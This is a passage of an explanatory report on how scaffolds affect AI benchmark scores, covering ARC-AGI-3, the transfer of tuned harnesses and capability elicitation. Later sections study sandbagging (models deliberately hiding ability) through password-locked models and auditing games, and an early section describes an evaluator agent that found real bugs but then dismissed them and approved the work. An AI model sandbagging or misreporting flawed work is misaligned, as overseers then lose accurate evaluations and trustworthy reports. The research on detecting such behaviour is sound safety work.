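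Costs fell as reasoning effort rose because, ARC Prize explains, a model that reasons more finishes the games in fewer actions and so makes fewer calls. The adapter was also cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level, by a third at max and by 60% at medium, so extra compute can't explain its advantage. In most comparisons between a plain baseline and a refinement loop or a team, the better score cost more.

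*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) drew a stronger conclusion. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the ability to learn anything a person can.) The title is partly right, because Astra would not have reached 99.9% without the adapter. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in July, and it scored 38.3%. On the semi-private games with ARC Prize's own scaffold, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter added 36 points for Astra at max effort. Because the scaffold and the model interact, both gains depend on which is changed first, but a large part of the improvement clearly came from the model.

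### December: the gap differs by company

ARC Prize released its results for the year on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores in the Standard harness for the leading models of three companies, and adapter scores for two of them:

| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (probably) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
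| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

The second figure for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which does not name the scaffold. The list's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores, so Claude's is probably an adapter score too.

If so, the adapters meet the "same sign" grade of transfer across three companies. The gains differ widely in size, partly because all three models finish near 100%, so the model that starts lowest has the most to gain. The ranking also changes, with Claude leading GPT by 11 points in the Standard harness but trailing it by 2 with the adapters. The results don't cover untuned use, because each company's adapter uses that company's own features.

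The list is easy to misread because it mixes scores from different scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July on ARC Prize's common scaffold, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in November on a different one. About 17 points of that 68-point difference appear to come from the change of scaffold. Comparing the Opus score with Fable's Standard score gives an improvement of 51 points, which is still remarkable for a period of under four months.

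Specialized systems compete separately, on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won that competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. Ranking this score between those of Claude and GPT in the Standard harness would be wrong, because the games were different and Tufa Labs built its system for the contest.

### Should every model get the same scaffold?

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation argues for a common scaffold on the grounds that people can raise scores on the benchmark by putting their own insight into a scaffold, without making the model any better at anything else. Some scaffolds that researchers built around a few of the public games did very well on one unseen game and failed completely on another. The human testers also had no briefing and no tools. Giving every model the same prompt and interface prevents a company from raising its score with better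 engineering around the model.

A common scaffold also makes it easier to distinguish between models. The three leading models score within 3 points of one another with their adapters, but their Standard scores span 31 points. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are practically tied with the adapter, but the newer model leads by nearly 8 points in the Standard harness.

The argument for testing models with each company's own settings is that a common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in its products, so a scaffold that removes the reasoning tests them in a condition that few users will meet. A neutral interface can't easily fix this, because only the company's own system can read the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, and ARC Prize can't copy it into a plain text prompt. Discarding a model's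 reasoning also makes the comparison with people less fair, because the human testers in the baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

Much of the dispute is about why the Standard harness lowers some models' scores more than others'. It may suit the way Anthropic's models work, in which case Claude's lead is partly an accident of the interface. Or Claude may write more useful notes, which is a real skill that people would want in an assistant that works for days. The published scores fit either explanation. Giving GPT and Gemini a short, general instruction about what to write down would help to separate them. If the gap then shrank a lot, it would mean that GPT and Gemini could take good notes but hadn't been doing so.

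The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's July results by proposing to bar scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that are open to every user of a company's API. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

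This standard clearly allows retained reasoning and compaction, and excludes a scaffold with hints about the games. Berman's scaffold is harder to classify because it was built for ARC-AGI-3, but it uses Claude Code, a general product, and the additions contain almost no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's separate rule against tools keeps such systems off its main leaderboard, but that rule reflects a choice about which ability to test, which doesn't matter to a user who wants a game solved.

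ARC Prize now treats the two scaffolds as measuring different things and reports their scores separately. The Standard score is better for comparing models given identical help, while the adapter score is better for estimating what that company's customers can expect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly distinguishes testing a fixed prompt from looking for the best a model can do.

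A common scaffold can still include a memory. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won ARC Prize's 2026 award for papers, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Every company's model could use a record like that on equal terms. It would not preserve private reasoning, and ARC Prize would have to allow code, but no model would lose its early discoveries when the conversation grew too long.

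## Does a scaffold tuned on one model or task work on another?

A scaffold tuned on one model or task often helps on another, but usually less than on the original, and sometimes not at all. General fixes, such as a reliable way to run shell commands, carry over best, while corrections for one model's habits carry over worst. Some scaffolds also get much of their score from code that solves one benchmark's questions.

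### Tuning by hand and by search

To tune a scaffold by hand, an engineer runs it, reads the logs and fixes whatever went wrong. In Anthropic's 2026 account of a scaffold that builds whole web applications, one Claude agent wrote the application and another, the evaluator, tested it. In early runs the evaluator found real bugs, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the evaluator's prompt, repeating this for several rounds until the grading was reasonable. The finished prompt therefore contains corrections for one model's leniency.

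In an automated search, a model tunes the scaffold in place of an engineer. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model looks for patterns in its failed runs and proposes small changes to address them. The system accepts a change only after regression testing, which checks that it doesn't break what already worked. Other searches keep the version with the highest development score (its score on the tasks used for tuning).

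Keeping the highest score makes a search look better than it is. Suppose five versions are equally good, but chance moves each one's score by a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 4.7 points above the versions' true level on average, and this apparent gain will vanish on new tasks.

A scaffold can also overfit in more lasting ways. It overfits to a task if it contains rules or hints that help only with the tuning tasks, and to a model if it corrects habits that other models don't have. These need separate tests. If a scaffold was tuned with GPT-5.4, testing it on new tasks with GPT-5.4 doesn't show whether it works with Claude. If it is instead tested with Claude on the tuning tasks, any gain may come from hints specific to those tasks.

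*HarnessCompass* (2026) tests a coding scaffold on both a new model and new tasks. Its developers tuned the scaffold with GPT-5.4, froze it, and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tuning tasks and from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks. Only the 3.4-point gain is evidence of transfer to a new model and new tasks at once. With only about 50 tuning tasks, the larger gain could be chance. *TransHarness* (2026) has a stricter design. Its developers tune the scaffold on a separate set of 100 tasks, freeze it, and test it on entirely different benchmarks.

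### Twenty games the builders never saw

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested transfer to new tasks with the games of ARC-AGI-3. They used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and had each of these nine combinations build three scaffolds from a nearly empty starting point. Each of the 27 scaffolds played five development games. The model that had built it then received the code, logs and scores and could revise anything, and it did this twice without human help. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on 20 held-out games, 2,025 evaluations in total. The average scores were:

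| Version | Development games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| After two revisions | 34.6 | 27.3 |
| Gain | +8.4 | +2.8 |

The held-out gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. With 27 scaffolds, the study could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points, so its results can't distinguish a small benefit from none. The evidence that development scores overstated the benefit is stronger. The development gain was 5.62 points larger than the held-out gain, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77, although excluding one unusually favorable development game reduces that difference to 3.02.

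The small average also combines large gains and large losses. Held-out scores rose for 15 scaffolds and fell for 12. When Lehmann and Vahdati reran two scaffolds that GPT-5.6 Sol had built at the same effort level, the revisions again raised one score by about 31 points and lowered the other by about 17. In another case, Sol replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and short notes. This cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44 to 22. Sol had removed much the same kind of memory that helped it in OpenAI's July test, though it also made other changes.

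The models could have kept the existing version but never did. Choosing whichever of the three versions had the best development score would have kept the original in nine cases and gained 4.53 points on the held-out games (interval 0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing held-out results, so it needs a fresh test. Much better designs were possible. Tycho, a scaffold developed with human guidance, scored 100 on the same 20 games with Claude Opus 5, while the scaffolds that Opus 5 built for itself at the same effort averaged 40. However, Tycho's developers had used all 25 public games to choose its strategy.

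The study also includes a small test of transfer between models. When the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna played through Sol's scaffolds, they scored only 1 to 6 points higher on average than in their own, and 19 to 26 points lower than Sol did. Sol's revisions had changed its own scores by +33, −15 and −11 points, but the weaker models' scores by −5.5 to +8.2 points. Sol scored close to zero in scaffolds that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. A high score evidently needed both a good scaffold and a model able to use it, but each combination ran only once.

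### When the scaffold contains the solution

In Qian, Zhao and colleagues' *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), tuned scaffolds produced far larger gains. Various models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which answered questions about what people in short stories believe and want. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 0.488 to 0.763 across 57 runs. Every run beat the baseline, and the best reached 0.912. Most of the models that wrote scaffolds were stronger than GPT-5.4-mini, but it still averaged 0.681 in the six runs where it wrote its own.

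Each builder received 195 labelled questions, 5% of the total, drawn at random from the same four benchmarks as the test. Builders could check a scaffold on this sample as often as they liked, with some penalty to their grade, and typically did so five times. The best sample score exceeded the final score by only 0.021 on average. This drop was much smaller than in the ARC-AGI-3 study, probably because the hidden questions were of the same kinds as the sample, whereas each new game there has its own rules. Judging by the question counts, the test of 3,900 questions also seems to have included the 195 the builders had seen, but this could have added only about 0.01 to a typical score. The experiment therefore shows that the scaffolds transfer to new questions, but it did not test whether they transfer to new tasks.

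Code or fixed rules in the scaffolds often produced the answers. On the BigToM benchmark, many answers depend on whether a character saw something change, and a program can often work this out from the wording. In runs that recorded how they produced each answer, code or rules supplied about 94% of the answers on BigToM and between 36% and 51% on the other three benchmarks. Three scaffolds answered 98 to 100% of all the questions this way and scored between 0.879 and 0.908, so replacing GPT-5.4-mini with any other model would hardly have changed their scores.

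Qian and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because finding the structure of a task is part of the builder's skill. That is reasonable if the builder is the model being tested. But not all of the gain came from better reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini. Some of it probably did, since one scaffold that used code for only 10% of the questions reached 0.664.

The builders also wrote new scaffolds tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its average score rose from 0.761 to 0.871. Nearly all of that gain came from BigToM, and Gemini's score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Because these scaffolds were new, the result doesn't show how GPT-5.4-mini's scaffolds would perform on Gemini unchanged.

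### Tuning or simply trying again?

Tuning a scaffold requires running the tasks many times, so a tuned scaffold should beat the same number of plain attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method had five rounds or attempts per task. When the models had no access to test results, the starting scaffold averaged 68.2% and the tuned one 67.4%. Five attempts with the starting scaffold, from which the model selected one, scored 72.3%.

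Test results helped plain sampling more than they helped the search. The search solved 79.0% of the tasks in at least one of its five rounds, while five attempts with the unchanged scaffold solved 82.0%. When the researchers tuned on some tasks and tested on others, the three models' scores changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. Tuning looked much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a method that adapted the scaffold to each game separately beat ordinary refinement by 80%. That result provides little evidence about transfer, because each scaffold only had to work on one game.

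### Moving a tuned scaffold to new models

Several research teams that design agents automatically have kept a scaffold fixed and changed the model. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned its scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex and tried it on six other models. All six improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 points, and their average gain of 9.8 points was similar to GPT-5.3-Codex's 8.4. This would meet the "same sign" and "untuned use" grades, but the test was probably very small. The paper uses an 18-task held-out set elsewhere, and if the transfer test used it too, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 8.3 points amounts to about one and a half tasks.

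*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) also reports only gains, from 2.3 to 10.1 points in five new settings. Two of these settings appear to be the original model, GPT-5.4, at different levels of reasoning effort. It gained 7.3 points at the level used for tuning but only 2.3 at each of the levels above and below. The difference is four or five of the 89 tasks, so it could be chance. The new models were also tested on the tasks used for tuning, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from hints about those tasks.

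*VERSE* (2026) provides the main counterevidence. It found that ten coding scaffolds tuned with a small model gave two larger open-weight models almost no benefit on average. Its explanation is that fixes for common tool errors, such as wrong quotation marks in shell commands, carry over to other models, but corrections for one model's behavior don't. That would explain much of the disagreement between studies, because searches for better scaffolds differ in which kind of fix they find.

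A scaffold may not transfer much better to a closely related model than to an unrelated one. *HarnessNet* (2026) tuned a four-agent scaffold on Qwen3.5-9B for household tasks in a text-based simulation. With that scaffold, a Gemma model from another company completed 68.8% of the test tasks, while Ornith1.5-9B, a further-trained version of the same Qwen model, completed 49.5%. Without the scaffold, both models failed most of the tasks.

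### Moving a prompt

Prompts are easier to move than whole scaffolds, but wording tuned for one model can be wrong for another. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares prompts tuned for two models, learns how they differ, and rewrites new prompts accordingly. With OpenAI's o3 as the new model, the paper reports improvements of 27.39% on SWE-Bench and 39.44% on Terminal-Bench over using the old prompt unchanged. These appear to be relative gains, so a prompt that solved 30 of 100 tasks would solve about 38 after a 27% improvement. The comparison does not show whether the unchanged prompt was better or worse than an untuned one.

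*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and tested it on the other ten, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and most transfers were neutral or harmful. Transfer could also work from one model to another but not in reverse. However, in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned for a smaller Flash model raised a larger Pro model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably, while output formats and company-specific formatting need adjustment, which may explain the mixed results.

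Zhang and Zhang's RCCM tests whether the same fixed prompt change has the same effect on five small open-weight models, rather than tuning a prompt on one model and moving it to another. One change replaced full reasoning with very brief notes. On 120 mathematics questions, it raised Phi's correct answers from 83 to 98 (20 wrong answers became right and 5 right ones became wrong) but lowered Qwen's from 88 to 56 (5 became right and 37 became wrong).

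Follow-up tests with a similar request, for at most three short lines, suggest why. Phi often ran out of tokens before finishing. In one test, the request corrected 14 answers. All 14 had previously hit the token limit, and 12 now finished within it. On 60 new questions, doubling the limit removed Phi's gain in one set of runs and reduced it in two others. Given the same request, Qwen wrote only about four tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning, and its score fell by more than 50 points. The effect of the wording thus depended on both the model and the token limit, which is part of the scaffold.

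### Training a model inside a scaffold

Developers can also tune the model to the scaffold. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If every attempt uses the same scaffold, the model learns that scaffold's tool names, message formats and way of ending a task along with more general skills. Some of the gain may then depend on using a scaffold with the same conventions.

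*OpenForgeRL* (2026) shows this effect with an open-weight Qwen model and three scaffolds, using the same tasks and method throughout. The scores are in per cent:

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| In all three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 and 4.6 in the scaffolds the model had not seen. Training in all three improved scores in each, but left no unfamiliar scaffold to test. *DCAS* (2026) gives reason to doubt that variety in training is enough. It reports that a model trained on many formats scored about 51% in Claude Code but 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Another trained model dropped from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Models without this extra training varied less between scaffolds, so the training probably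 caused the larger gaps.

Sometimes a tuned scaffold mainly repairs damage from training. In *CoTrace* (2026), training on example solutions lowered a model's score in mini-SWE-agent from 34.7% to 24.7%. A scaffold tuned together with the model brought the score back to 35.0%, and the number of tasks on which the model submitted no code change fell from 155 to 64. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that training a weaker model to imitate an expert's complete runs can make it work less well with a scaffold tuned for it. Correcting the model only at points it reached in its own attempts avoided this problem.

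All of this evidence comes from models that outsiders can train. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained in a different scaffold, so the evidence for commercial models is indirect and mixed. The GPT models' large losses outside Codex in Ramp's tests fit the explanation, but Arjmandi found no clear advantage for either company's own scaffold. Qian and colleagues compared builders in their makers' coding tools and in Cursor, which works with models from several companies. Scaffolds built in the makers' tools scored only 0.013 higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

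### What Anthropic dropped when the model changed

People who maintain a scaffold face the transfer problem with every new model, even if they stay with one company. Anthropic's application-building scaffold went through three versions of Claude:

| Part of the scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent when the conversation grows long | Yes | No | No |
| Work split into one feature at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
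| Separate evaluator | No | After each feature | After the whole build |
| Planner that expands a short request | No | Yes | Yes |

Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Summarizing the conversation didn't fix this, so the scaffold started a fresh agent with written notes on what remained. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the restarts "dead weight" on that model. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for over two hours without splitting the job into features.

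The evaluator became less useful with Opus 4.6. It was unnecessary for work the model already did reliably, but it still caught missing features in harder applications. In a music program, for instance, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record. The planner stayed because without it, Opus 4.6 started building from a short request with no specification and produced an application with fewer features.

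The account is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because it rests on an engineer's judgment of a few applications, without repeated runs or a benchmark. It does illustrate how to find which parts of a scaffold a new model still needs. The engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically, but could not reproduce the earlier quality or tell which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better.

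## What do transferred gains show about underlying capability?

A transferred gain shows that several models can do more with a scaffold than they did in the baseline condition. It doesn't show by itself that the models already had the ability, because the scaffold may have supplied part of it. A scaffold that gives every model the same help will tend to raise every model's score.

### From a higher score to a latent ability

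The common argument has four steps:

1. Nobody changed the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
2. Its score rose.
3. So the ability was already in the model, and the scaffold only brought it out.
4. The score rose on several models, so the ability is general.

Step 1 is true of prompts, refinement loops and teams, but what a system does depends on more than the weights. It also depends on the scaffold's code, the tools, the answer key behind oracle feedback, and whatever the person who wrote the prompt worked out in advance. Step 2 concerns the measured score, which can rise because the grading program can parse more of the answers. Step 3 follows only if nothing outside the model could have produced the extra correct answers. Step 4 uses "general" in two senses. A gain on several models shows that the scaffold works across models, but only results on other tasks could show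 that an ability extends to them.

Step 3 also depends on what it means for a model to have an ability, which the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) discuss in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a useful working definition. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. The paper's example is translating single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not.

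Many structured prompts fall somewhere between the translator and the dictionary. The snail prompt, for example, supplied the only hard part, so a model that solves the problem with that prompt may still be unable to find the procedure on its own.

### Four ways to get from 40% to 64%

Suppose that three companies' models each score 40% on a test, and that a scaffold raises all three to 64%. By the grades of transfer, this is as good as it gets. The gain has the same sign and size on every model, and nobody adjusted the scaffold. Yet at least four different things could have happened:

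- More computation. The scaffold lets the model write much longer solutions, and the extra reasoning raises its accuracy.
- Selection among attempts. The model makes two independent attempts at each question, each with a 40% chance of success, and an answer key keeps a right one if there is one. The score is 1 − 0.6², or 64%.
- Supplied information. Code in the scaffold answers 40% of the questions, and the model answers 40% of the rest. The score is 40 + 0.4 × 60, again 64%.
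- A removed obstacle. The model was solving 64% of the questions all along, but the grading program could read only five in eight of its answers, and 64 × 5/8 is 40. The scaffold fixes the format.

A different test picks out each one:

| Explanation | Test | Score if it is right | Score if one of the others is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | Let the plain model write one equally long solution | 64% | 40% |
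| Selection | Score one attempt from the scaffold, chosen at random | 40% | 64% |
| Information | Put a model that solves nothing into the scaffold | 40% | 0% |
| Removed obstacle | Grade the plain model's original answers by hand | 64% | 40% |

Real scaffolds mix these ingredients, so their results will usually fall between the two columns. The categories also overlap. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, a token limit cut Phi off mid-solution, and removing that obstacle requires more computation. Many obstacles have nothing to do with grading. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the models' reasoning was being discarded, and the right test was to restore it and change nothing else.

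The four explanations support step 3 to very different degrees. Removing an obstacle supports it best, since the model had already done the work. If more computation explains the gain, the weights were sufficient, but only with enough computation, and the UK AI Security Institute's budget curves show how much a score can depend on that amount. If selection explains it, the model sometimes produces a right answer but may not be able to identify it. If the scaffold supplied the information, the gain shows only that the model can use it, and if the scaffold's code gave the answers, the gain doesn't show even that.

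Selecting a correct answer from several attempts is also weaker evidence of capability when the answer is easy to get by luck. On multiple-choice questions, such as those in CommonSenseQA, even random guessing can reach a high score if attempts are checked against an answer key, and that gain would transfer to any model that can name an untried option. A correct proof among 32 attempts is much stronger evidence, because correct proofs are rarely produced by chance.

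### What transfer can and can't rule out

If a gain transfers to five models, the cause is probably not a fault in one of them or a lucky run. But all five could have needed the same computation, benefited from the same answer key, received the same hints or been scored by the same faulty grading program. Qian and colleagues' builders wrote some scaffolds that answered nearly every question with code. Those scaffolds would probably transfer almost perfectly, because the code rather than the model would produce most of the answers.

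If the models differ in strength, the sizes of the gains can be more informative than their signs. In the same invented scaffolds, a weaker model that scores 20% alone would reach 36% with the answer key and two attempts, 52% with code that answers 40% of the questions, and 32% with the grading fixed. The information in the code therefore helps the weaker model more than it helped the others, while the answer key and the fixed grading help it less. These figures assume that every question is equally hard for a given model and that the grading program misses the same share of every model's answers, so real data are unlikely to be this tidy. Still, a gain that is largest on the weakest models is a reason to check whether the scaffold contains answers.

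### Why success and failure aren't symmetrical

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. Researchers studying people allow for both kinds of mismatch, but the paper argues that researchers studying language models almost always worry only about the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the second can occur in a language model. A model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer a test question in the required format, yet may still assign the right continuation a higher probability than the others.

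A model's best possible score on a fixed task is the highest score it could get with any scaffold. Apart from chance variation, its score with any one scaffold is a lower bound on that maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games were lower bounds of this kind, and the first was far below what the model could achieve. A gain that transfers to five models raises the lower bound for each of them.

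An upper bound is much harder to get, because it has to cover scaffolds that nobody has tried. More runs in the same scaffold don't solve this. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate in that scaffold is probably below 3%, but it could still succeed most of the time in another. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly argue that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that brings it out may exist and be hard to find.

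Lower bounds also need some care, because they apply first to the whole system and carry over to the model only if the scaffold didn't supply the answers. Researchers can check this by reading the scaffold, but they can't discover the prompt that would have worked by inspecting a failed run.

### When elicitation can set an upper bound

Upper bounds matter most when a developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluators replace the people or models they are worried about with substitutes that are at least as dangerous, so if the substitutes can't do the harm, the originals can't either.

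For human misuse, the comparison depends mostly on labor and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches any likely group of lone attackers, and both can read the same published research on scaffolds. But no team can reproduce the work of everyone who might improve those scaffolds over the coming years. The bound therefore holds only while the deployment stays roughly as it was, and the developer has to repeat the evaluation as methods improve. Repeating it works if the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can respond to worrying results.

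The harder problem is that the model might perform better in use than it did in the test. Evaluators can try to close this gap with prompts or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the task. Fine-tuning can put an upper bound on performance in use only if the training tasks include the kinds of cases where the model would otherwise underperform, the training rewards better performance, and the training also changes the model's behavior on the test.

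Redwood Research gives several ordinary reasons why training a model on demonstrations might fail to bring out its full capability. There may be too few demonstrations to learn from, or the human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could make them worse. Finally, evaluators can test an elicitation method only against performance that somebody has already seen, so they can't detect when it misses a capability that no known method brings out.

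The argument for an upper bound on a model's capability depends on how the evaluators' effort to improve its performance compares with the effort others will make later. Even many failed scaffolds support that argument only if they were good scaffolds, and one sign that a scaffold was worth trying is that it improves other models' performance.

### Tests on models with a hidden skill

An ordinary model's true ability is unknown, so nobody can say how much of it a prompt has brought out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They could measure the models' skill directly with the password, and then tried to recover it without the password.

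On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains so little to learn from. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, however many the researchers used. When the researchers had no good demonstrations and could only mark the model's attempts right or wrong, training still often worked, but success depended heavily on whether any of the model's first attempts were right.

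The comparison with prompting comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where sandbagging means hiding one's true ability. One team prepared five models, two of which had a hidden skill, and another team had to identify which models had it. Prompting was unreliable. It raised the scores of one of the two models by less than those of some ordinary models, and even apparently irrelevant prompts helped ordinary models. Before it could train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly.

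Training on one correct demonstration of the task recovered the full hidden performance of both models, though the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. This is direct evidence that failure after many prompts does not establish the limit of a model's capability, since the researchers knew the skill was there and a determined search with prompts still missed it.

The same experiments show why a gain from training doesn't prove that a skill was hidden. One ordinary model improved by 10 points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration. One of the two models with a hidden skill improved by about 35 points on a set of security exercises, although the password added only 13. At least some of the remaining 22 points must have come from something other than the skill the researchers had hidden. The clearest case is tic-tac-toe, where one demonstration brought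 most of the models close to a perfect score. Their opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration supplied the information needed to win every game, and a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen.

Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. It is evidently easier to recover a hidden skill than to tell whether a skill was hidden or new.

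Both studies used artificially hidden skills, and Taylor and colleagues warn that these may be easier to recover than skills a model conceals for other reasons. In a small-scale test, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models with the skill hidden from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as a strong method and the most widely adopted.

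*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* applies similar reasoning to a skill that nobody hid. Training on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1 substantially improved the reasoning of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The paper suggests that the ability may have been partly latent in the larger model. This is plausible because 29 examples can hardly teach mathematics from nothing, but larger models may also learn more from each example. Either way, results from the smaller models would have been a poor guide to whether the training would help the larger one.

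### The case for scoring the whole system

A good objection to separating a model's capability from its scaffold is that people use the two together. If a company's coding assistant fixes 80% of the bugs it receives, its customers have no reason to care whether that is due to the weights, the search tool or the retry loop. And since every score is obtained with some scaffold, it may be impossible to measure "underlying capability" in isolation.

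In the Center for AI Safety's results on SWE-Bench Pro, the gain from buying a larger model can depend on the system it runs in. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4%. In Codex, they scored 54.7% and 52.1%. A buyer who uses Codex but saw only the Terminus-2 scores would pay for the larger model expecting to gain 13 points, when the difference in Codex is less than 3.

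SWE-bench, which runs a popular set of software benchmarks, has one leaderboard for coding systems and another for models. The first accepts any system, including those that make several attempts and review them. The second runs every model in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, to compare the models themselves. It still measures systems, each made up of a model and that scaffold, which Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts at about 9,000 lines of Python.

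The objection is right about finished products but weaker when part of the system will change. A company that replaces the model in its assistant needs to know whether the old gain came from the scaffold's tools, which will still be there, or from correcting a fault the new model doesn't have. Someone using the scaffold for tasks unlike those in the benchmark needs to know whether it contains answers to the benchmark's questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider scaffolds that other people will build. In all three cases, the system's score is useful only when combined with tests for the four explanations.

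### A forecast with low and high elicitation

The gap between a model's score in a simple scaffold and in the best one can change quickly, as a forecast from early 2025 shows. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made two predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people had checked for clarity and fairness. The low-elicitation forecast assumed a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast also drew on the best publicly reported results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

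The forecasts had two stages. The first fitted a straight line to the frontier models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and extended it to future release dates. The second used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score. Here is how the forecasts turned out:

| | Simple scaffold | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for early 2026 | 55% | 85% |
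| Scores near that date | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| Forecast date for reaching 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| What happened | 97.0% by September 2026 | 93.9%, probably around April 2026 |

(The introduction to the paper gives 55% and 85%, while its abstract gives 54% and 87%.)

The high forecast was fairly accurate. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about 4 points below the prediction. Steel's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos at 93.9%, as a new entry alongside a model from April 2026, so a model passed 90% close to the predicted date.

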